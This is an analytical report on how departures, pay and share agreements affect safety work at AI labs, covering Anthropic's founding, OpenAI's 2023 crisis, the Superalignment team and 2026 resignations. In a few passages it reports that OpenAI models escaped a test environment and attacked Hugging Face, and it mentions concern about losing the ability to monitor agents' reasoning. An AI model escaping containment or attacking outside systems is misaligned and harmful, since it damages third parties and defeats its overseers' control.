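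Amodei refused to enter this kind of auction in 2025. He said that matching Meta's offers would compromise Anthropic's "principles of fairness", because an employee whom Mark Zuckerberg happened to pick shouldn't earn ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague. Matching outside offers also gives every employee a reason to seek one. Suppose everyone in a team of 100 earns $1 million and ten of them receive offers of $10 million. Matching those ten offers would cost an extra $90 million, while raising the whole team to $10 million each would cost an extra $900 million.

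By contrast, Hoffmann and Vladimirov's model of departures implies that paying equally good workers differently can be the cheapest way to prevent a run. But the model assumes that workers care only about money. If people also resent earning much less than a colleague for the same work, unequal pay could itself set off departures.

Anthropic lost at least two engineers to Meta, Joel Pobar and Anton Bakhtin. Amodei said others "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg", and that Meta was trying to buy attachment to the mission, which money can't buy. The claim is plausible, but Anthropic's value later rose so much that many people who stayed for the mission probably also made the better financial choice.

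A non-compete clause restricts where someone can work next. English courts will enforce one only if it protects a legitimate business interest and goes no further than necessary. DeepMind reportedly pays full salary while the clause applies, which can be up to a year. This removes most of the financial loss, but a year is a long time in AI research, and a new employer may not want to wait. In 2025, Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, publicly urged staff not to sign such contracts.

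Since 2024, California's ban on noncompete clauses has applied wherever the contract was signed. A British court doesn't have to follow that rule, so a researcher in London can face a restriction that her colleague in Mountain View does not. Such restrictions could slow the spread of dangerous methods between labs, but they could also delay a safety researcher who wants to leave a careless lab for a more careful one.

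Charity pledges can make an employee more or less likely to stay. An employee who has promised half of her shares to charity has half as much personal wealth at stake. But she may have made the promise because she cares a great deal about what the charity could do with the money. If she forfeits $3 million in shares, the charity loses $1.5 million, which might bother her more than her own loss. Anthropic employees who pledge shares also gain Class E votes, which let them influence the company without threatening to leave.

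### What a listing does to the hold

The terms of a tender offer determine how much it loosens a private company's hold on its staff. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reports that in 2025 Anthropic let current and former staff with at least two years' service sell up to 20% of their shares, with a limit of $2 million each. Nobody had to stay just to be included, but the limits kept most of an early employee's wealth in the company.

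A listing goes much further, because it eventually lets employees sell all of their vested shares whenever the company's trading rules allow. The listing doesn't reduce the value of the unvested shares they would forfeit by leaving. But forfeiting $3 million matters less to someone who has just sold shares for $30 million and can now afford to retire, start a company or work for a charity. Anthropic's listing may therefore make it easier for staff to leave for a cause than for a rival, which still has to replace their unvested shares.

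Companies that go public usually stop insiders from selling for about 180 days. Anthropic's restriction comes off in stages, and some employees could sell a small part of their shares on the first day of trading. Most holders should be free of it by about mid-May 2027. The following year will be a better test than any period so far of whether the mission keeps staff at the company. If safety researchers with plenty of saleable shares stay while similar colleagues in other jobs leave, belief in the mission is a likely reason. A rising share price would complicate the comparison by giving anyone with a lot left to earn a financial reason to stay.

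### The cost of holding people with money

Financial incentives can keep a safety researcher at a company she no longer believes in, and can discourage her from saying so. If she thinks that criticising a product launch carries a 10% chance of dismissal, her expected loss is $300,000 if she has $3 million in unvested shares, and $5.7 million if she has $57 million. The danger she wants to warn about is the same in both cases.

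Her judgement may suffer even if nobody would punish her. If she owns $60 million in shares and expects a safety delay to lower their price by 5%, she expects the delay to cost her $3 million. She may sincerely come to believe that the evidence for a delay is too weak. This particularly matters for a safety-focused organisation, which needs its staff to recognise when the commercially attractive decision is the wrong one.

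OpenAI's crisis in 2023 shows how this could affect a whole workforce. The board dismissed Altman, reportedly in part over safety, yet nearly all the staff took his side. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* points out that they held valuable shares, and the dismissal threatened the company's valuation of more than $80 billion. Money gave them a strong reason to want him back, but not the only one. Many also trusted Altman, and the board had told them very little about why it dismissed him.

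The best reply is that a safety team can't do much if its members keep leaving. The studies of sudden deaths found that a researcher's close collaborators suffered lasting losses. A person who has spent three years learning how a lab trains its models is also hard to replace. A researcher who stays despite some doubts can still find a dangerous flaw or argue against a launch, while her successor might know less and be more eager to please.

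Employees who own their shares outright can also become more independent. An engineer with $10 million in saleable shares can criticise her employer more freely than a colleague who depends on next month's salary. The danger comes mainly from what the company can still take away. A safety-focused lab could keep much of the benefit by vesting shares in small, frequent instalments, protecting the unvested shares of anyone dismissed for raising a safety concern, and letting former staff sell on the same terms as current staff. It should never put shares that people have already earned at risk if they won't promise to keep quiet, as OpenAI's former exit agreements did.

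## Reported departures: what happened to the research and the promises

When a safety team closes soon after its leader resigns, the resignation may not have caused the closure. The leader may have resigned because executives had already stopped supporting the team. Even then, the resignation could have contributed to the closure if the leader was the only person who might have won that support back.

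A case is easier to judge if we know what the company had promised or what the team was doing before the departure, what happened afterwards, and whether the company was already breaking its promise. Suppose a company promises a team 100 chips but supplies only 30, then only 20 after the team's leader resigns. The team is now 80 chips short, but her departure probably explains at most 10 of those.

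The comparison works best for a mission commitment, which is a promise about purpose or safety specific enough for an outsider to judge whether the company kept it. AI labs rarely make promises that specific. Most of the evidence comes from press reports, which rely heavily on former employees and anonymous colleagues.

### The group that founded Anthropic

In 2019, a year after publishing its Charter, OpenAI set up a profit-making arm and accepted $1 billion from Microsoft. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020, and he and several colleagues founded Anthropic in 2021. According to 10News, they cited concerns about governance. OpenAI had become more commercial before they left, so their departure looks more like a result of that change than its cause.

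The research continued at both companies. Members of the group had helped develop a way of training models on human ratings of their answers, which OpenAI later used for ChatGPT and Anthropic used for Claude. OpenAI also kept making safety promises, including its most ambitious in 2023. Its main loss, which is harder to observe, was the opposition its later decisions might have met from several senior people who were now running a competitor.

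### The mass hire that never happened

When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Microsoft offered to employ him and any colleagues who wanted to follow. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff then signed a letter saying they might join Microsoft. Altman was back within days. Microsoft's offer had helped reverse the board's decision, although almost nobody took it up.

The threat worked because it changed what a dismissal would achieve. The directors would have had the same company under a leader they trusted more only if the staff had stayed. If the staff had left together, the directors would have governed an empty company while the same people built the same systems at Microsoft, with no charter or nonprofit board above them. The employees wrote in their letter that the board had told executives that destroying the company would be consistent with its mission. That might be true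 if the researchers scattered or gave up the work, but is much harder to defend if they all move to one large company.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the staff. Suppose the directors think OpenAI would be 10 points better for the world under a new leader, but that moving everyone to Microsoft would make things 20 points worse. If p is the chance that the staff leave together, dismissing Altman is worthwhile on average only when

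10 × (1 − p) > 20 × p,

which means that p must be below one in three. The board has the same legal power whatever p is, but above one in three it does more harm than good by using it.

A board can lower p before it acts by explaining its reasons, choosing a successor whom researchers respect, and finding out whether the safety staff would support it. OpenAI's board did little of this. Microsoft was also an unusually capable rival employer, because it already had rights to use OpenAI's technology and could supply the computing power. Without an offer like Microsoft's, each researcher would have had to find a job separately, and far fewer might have left.

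Nobody knows how many signatories would have moved. Once most of their colleagues had signed, signing carried little risk and refusing would have been conspicuous. The signatures were also weak evidence of what staff thought of OpenAI's approach to safety. Fortune (2024) described the revolt as a display of unity around a common mission, but within six months several prominent insiders had quit and accused the company of abandoning its principles.

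Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman and told him about it, said he deeply regretted his part. He and several other directors left the board. According to a *New Yorker* investigation summarised by Tech Brew, Altman's allies have since filled the board, and an inquiry into the allegations against him produced no written report.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, has since returned to join the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its Safety and Security Committee, according to the OpenAI Foundation. The committee oversees safety practices across the company. But even a more independent board would have to worry about a mass departure.

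### The Superalignment team and its 20%

In July 2023, four months before the crisis, OpenAI set up a team led by Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company gave itself four years to solve the problem and promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

The promise gave a number but no schedule. In Kahn (2024), *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a person familiar with the team's work gave three very different ways to read it and said that nobody had told the team which was right. In the table, one unit is 1% of a year's use of the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

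| Reading | Each of the first three years | Fourth year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 units | 20 units | 80 units |
| 5% every year | 5 units | 5 units | 20 units |
| Most of it at the end | 1–2 units | 14–17 units | 20 units |

The *New Yorker* later reported that the team received only about 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. If that figure uses the same base, OpenAI fell far short under the first two readings, but under the third it hadn't yet broken its promise when it closed the team. The company had also written that it expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted work done elsewhere. The promise was a weak commitment to the mission because it allowed all of these readings.

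Kahn's six or so sources were sure that the team got little computing power. It had a share of the ordinary computing budget, which OpenAI reviewed every quarter, and executives routinely turned down its requests for more. Bob McGrew, a research vice-president, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment.

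The promise was therefore failing before the team's leaders resigned in May 2024. But Sutskever had effectively left six months earlier. He never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement and, according to people familiar with the team, had no access to its research. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage grew worse after November, and another said it had existed from the start. Together, these accounts suggest that losing Sutskever aggravated a problem he hadn't been able to solve.

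The sources also thought he was the only member with enough influence to win computing power for the team. That influence seems to have mattered a great deal, because OpenAI's executives controlled the one resource the team couldn't get elsewhere. In the studies of sudden deaths, by contrast, a star's funding connections hardly mattered to the people left behind.

Leike resigned within days of Sutskever's formal departure. OpenAI then told the 25 or so remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other groups. By then the team had published a study of how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one, but a source said a lack of computing power had held back more ambitious ideas. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company would focus more on testing the models it was developing and less on theoretical work about future ones.

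OpenAI's safety reorganisation could have been an improvement. Holmes argues in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that safety researchers might achieve more inside the main research group than isolated in their own team. Holmes also thought critics had good reason to doubt that OpenAI would give safety enough priority under the new structure. The amount of computing power the 25 researchers got afterwards would be a useful test, but OpenAI hasn't published it.

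Many of their colleagues still left after the move. In August 2024, Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* reported a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of the staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left.

### The agreements that kept leavers quiet

People leaving OpenAI before May 2024 had to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Kahn reports that OpenAI could take back the vested shares of anyone who broke it or even acknowledged that the clause existed. Staff were also told that they would lose their shares if they refused to sign. These shares were pay for work already done, whereas ordinary vesting puts only unearned shares at risk. Someone with $2 million in vested shares would have risked losing them all by publicly explaining why she left.

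After the news site Vox revealed the terms, Altman said he hadn't known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. He also said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and was changing its paperwork. Later that month, the company told former employees it wouldn't cancel their vested shares and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it.

A threat can silence people even if nobody carries it out. Some of Kahn's sources insisted on anonymity because they feared for their shares. The threat also weakens the historical record, because someone who left OpenAI before May 2024 and said nothing about safety may have had no complaint or may have been afraid of losing her shares. Outsiders couldn't allow for this at the time because the agreement was secret.

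### OpenAI's later safety teams

OpenAI has continued to open, close and rearrange its safety teams.

| Team | What OpenAI did | Its leader | The work afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Readiness | Disbanded it in October 2024 | Miles Brundage resigned | Other teams absorbed it |
| Mission Alignment | Disbanded it in February 2026, after 16 months | Joshua Achiam became "chief futurist", then left that summer | The other six or seven members moved to other teams, where OpenAI said they did similar work |
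| Safety Systems | Placed it under the head of research and safety in July 2026 | Johannes Heidecke left | Continued under an interim head |
| Preparedness | Reportedly split it up in July 2026, which OpenAI disputes | The first two had moved on by 2025 | Separate leaders for biological, cyber and other risks |

The timing of these departures varied. Brundage's resignation coincided with the end of his team, whereas Achiam stayed for months after OpenAI closed his. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports that Heidecke left after the restructuring, so his departure is unlikely to have caused it. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that merging safety into research would give safety teams an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models. Critics replied that a safety team inside the research organisation has less power to delay or block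 a launch.

A researcher who joins a project at the start can change how the company trains a model, while an independent reviewer may not see the model until a delay has become very expensive. But the researcher reports to people whose success depends on finishing the model.

The dispute over Preparedness, the team that assessed catastrophic risks, is partly about wording. In *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded the team and given its work to senior staff in existing groups. OpenAI answered that the team still existed, with research leaders for each kind of risk reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Neither side disputes that the work is divided by subject, and no one seems to have lost a job. In 2025 a spokesperson had already described the work as spread across several teams, so the change may have been smaller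 than it sounded. Constantin worried that no single team now sees all of the risks together.

The reports appeared during a wider round of departures from OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) also lists the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, and Sandhini Agarwal, a former leader of safety teams, among that summer's departures. One of its sources described the executive departures as the overdue removal of weak leaders, so an exit on such a list was not necessarily a resignation over safety.

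OpenAI's most serious known safety failure happened before the July changes, so they did not cause it either. Its models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that stronger safeguards had become more urgent because of the incident and early signs that its Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking.

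The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the models it planned to release next, and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI has said that on 28 August it began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, so the hold either ended quickly or didn't cover every large run.

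OpenAI's new monitoring system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. The 20% that OpenAI promised in 2023 is unrelated. It was a share of the company's total computing power, meant for research on future systems. Still, OpenAI accepted a substantial cost for safety two years after it closed the Superalignment team, following an accident that made the need much harder to ignore.

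### Resignations from Anthropic

Anthropic had mostly avoided public resignations over safety until 2026. That February, Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards, resigned in a letter reported by Global News. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen, including at Anthropic, how hard it is for people to let their values govern their actions, but he didn't say the company had broken any specific promise.

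Jacob Coxon's resignation in September had a much larger effect. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), he thought OpenAI's staff hadn't fully grasped the stakes. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but were caught in a race because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

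His criticism was narrower than the headlines suggested. He thought the safety work at the two companies couldn't withstand competitive pressure, and that private companies shouldn't make such decisions alone, but he didn't claim that the work was fake, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. HRD's *Anthropic researcher quits, warning AI could 'kill us all'* adds that Anthropic's reputation for safety had attracted him to the company only months earlier. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he expected that it would have to.

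By the before-and-after method, Coxon's departure is not evidence of a broken promise. It probably didn't damage safety research either, because he worked on making models more capable. It does show that he was sincere, because he left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. If he had been promised $4 million in shares over four years, two more months of work would have earned him $500,000 of them. He kept his OpenAI shares, though, so he still had a financial interest in the industry.

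Anthropic didn't immediately comment, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), but two of its senior researchers responded. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, wrote that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which means making a system far smarter than people act as people intend. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that employees worried more the more senior they were.

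### A promise that changed while the founders stayed

All seven of Anthropic's founders still work there, so the company is a useful test of whether keeping its leaders protects its commitments. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, which was unusually close to a real mission commitment. In February 2026 it replaced the policy with a version that dropped the commitment to pause regardless of what competitors do. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, told *TIME* that stopping alone wouldn't have helped anyone.

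Departures can't explain the change, because the same people made and withdrew the promise. Sharma had resigned earlier that month, but he wasn't a founder, and there is no public evidence that he left over the policy. This case shows that retaining staff isn't enough to ensure that a lab keeps its commitments.

Whether it also shows a weaker mission is a separate question. The founders can argue that a careful lab that stops alone hands the lead to a careless one, so the old promise might have defeated its own purpose. This argument is reasonable, but it applied equally in 2023, when they made the promise. Coxon resigned over the same reasoning. Anthropic has more recently said it is acting to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict, but outsiders can't check this because Anthropic decides when they conflict.

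New hires can also weaken a company's mission. Axios cites a source who said Amodei was worried about recruits coming for the money. Anthropic is growing so fast that its founders could all stay for another decade and still end up running a company whose staff have different goals.

### The AlphaFold team at DeepMind

DeepMind had finished AlphaFold2, its system for predicting protein structures, before most of the team changes. It published the method in July 2021. By August 2026, 13 of the paper's 29 authors had left.

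The AlphaFold team's decline from 29 people to 16 in about five years is close to normal turnover. The team lost roughly 11% of its remaining members each year, compared with SignalFire's estimate of 9% for engineers at large technology companies. At 9%, it would have lost about 11 people over the same period instead of 13.

John Jumper, who led the project, went to Anthropic in June 2026, and his colleagues Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel soon followed. Nolan reports that DeepMind had reassigned most of the original authors over the preceding year. Some still work in biology, on enzyme design, on genomics or at Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Others moved to nuclear fusion or the Gemini models. DeepMind was therefore already breaking up the team when Jumper left, although nobody has reported that as his reason.

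Research on protein structure continued without the original team. DeepMind had released the code and a database of predicted structures, so biologists elsewhere could use AlphaFold2 and build competing systems. Its successor, AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind developed with Isomorphic, came out in 2024. This fits the finding that outsiders can move into a field after a leading researcher dies, as long as they can read the earlier work. The researchers who joined Gemini work under stricter publication rules, so their next ideas may not spread as easily.

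Zeki found that DeepMind was gaining specialists in machine learning for science, so it hasn't given up science. But Arjun Kharpal of CNBC argues that Google is shifting attention from long-term projects towards making money from AI, according to The Week's *Google* (2026), a summary of press commentary on Demis Hassabis's move to chairman. If he is right, this shift explains both the reassignments and some of the resignations.

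### What departures spread and what they cost

A researcher who resigns may do more good with her skills elsewhere. Leike continued his alignment work at Anthropic. After leaving OpenAI, Christiano worked at his own research nonprofit and the US government's AI safety institute before joining the OpenAI Foundation's board. Few people could have gained that experience by staying at OpenAI.

The largest example is the founding of Anthropic, which created a second frontier lab with safety among its main aims and gave safety researchers another place to work. It also added a strong competitor to a race that staff at both companies now describe as dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* argues that an extra team usually makes every team less careful. The founders would reply that the race would have happened anyway, and that it is better to have a careful company near the front. Nobody can test this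 without knowing what OpenAI would have done if the founders had stayed.

Departures also change the balance of opinion inside labs. Suppose 20 of the 100 researchers at one lab would object to an unsafe launch, and so would 20 of the 50 at another. If ten objectors move from the first lab to the second, and the first replaces them with people who wouldn't object, its share of objectors falls from 20% to 10%, while the second lab's rises from 40% to 50%. The industry has as many objectors as before, but this is a worse distribution if the first lab is more likely to build something dangerous.

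Frequent exits also harm the research by interrupting long projects and unsettling the people who remain. These losses are easy to overlook because no one announces the experiments a team didn't run.

### Leaving or objecting from within

Some employees of frontier AI companies have tried to change the industry without leaving it. In July 2026 more than 1,100 of them signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing AI development. Fortune (2026) reports that the letter followed the escape of two OpenAI models from a test environment. By September it had more than 1,300 signatures. The signatories included Amodei and Kaplan of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, according to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*. The signatories argued that society might need the option to buy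 time, and that competition made it hard for any company to slow down alone.

Support from senior executives made the letter safer to sign and harder to dismiss. It also meant the signatories weren't really opposing their employers. They addressed their request to the government, and nobody threatened to resign if the companies carried on. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training afterwards, and Nolan attributes this partly to growing concern among staff. But the companies were also investigating models that had broken into other organisations' systems, which would have been enough reason to pause.

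In November 2023, OpenAI's staff got what they wanted within days because they had somewhere else to go and said they might go there. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that complaints have force because the people making them could leave, but that those who care most may leave first and no longer be there to complain. Safety researchers, by contrast with OpenAI's staff in 2023, have rarely threatened to leave together. Such a threat would be less effective than the one in 2023 if they were a small part of the workforce, though a lab preparing to go public might still want to avoid losing all of them in one week.

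Coxon's resignation attracted far more attention than the letter. More than 100 million people saw his posts, and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill in response, according to Huamani (2026). Sanders introduced one that month, but it hasn't become law. Fortune counts at least four earlier resignations or collective statements over safety since 2023, none of which had a comparable effect. Unlike in those cases, senior people still at the company publicly agreed with the person leaving. The effect depended on both Coxon, who could speak freely and had given up money to do it, and Hubinger and Marks, who could confirm that his view wasn't unusual inside Anthropic.

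Objecting from within works only if the company tolerates it. In June 2024 a group of current and former employees, mostly from OpenAI, asked labs to let staff raise safety concerns in public. OpenAI replied that rigorous debate was essential, and Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* notes that the company also set up an anonymous hotline. A hotline is useful for reporting a specific breach of the rules, but much less so for a researcher who thinks the company's whole strategy is too risky.

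In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR, an outside group investigating the Hugging Face attack. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* gives both sides. Korbak wrote that OpenAI fired him over how he had communicated with METR, and that it gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. OpenAI cited a "significant breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. Balesni thought the company was suggesting that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied.

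Outsiders can't settle this without seeing what the researchers sent to METR. A company has to be able to dismiss someone who leaks its secrets, and it may have legal reasons not to explain itself in public. But whoever is right, if colleagues can't tell what the three did wrong, the cautious response is to talk less to outside safety groups. David Robinson, who held a senior safety post at OpenAI, left soon afterwards. According to Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию*, he wrote in *The Atlantic* that he left because of the company's culture and its unsafe approach to developing AI.

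Hubinger and Marks publicly criticised the state of safety research at Anthropic, and neither had lost his job when the press reported it. This is mild evidence that Anthropic tolerates open disagreement better than OpenAI does. But they expressed opinions that Anthropic's leaders largely share, whereas the OpenAI dispute concerned what staff told an outside investigator about an embarrassing incident. Anthropic hasn't publicly faced a similar dispute.

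Whether a researcher should resign also depends on the job. A pretraining researcher who resigns slows the development of more capable models a little, and Anthropic loses no safety research. If the head of alignment science resigned, the company would lose some of its best safety work and a critic its executives have to listen to. Hubinger could agree with almost everything Coxon wrote and still have good reason to stay, provided Anthropic gives his team the computing power it needs and acts on some of what it finds.
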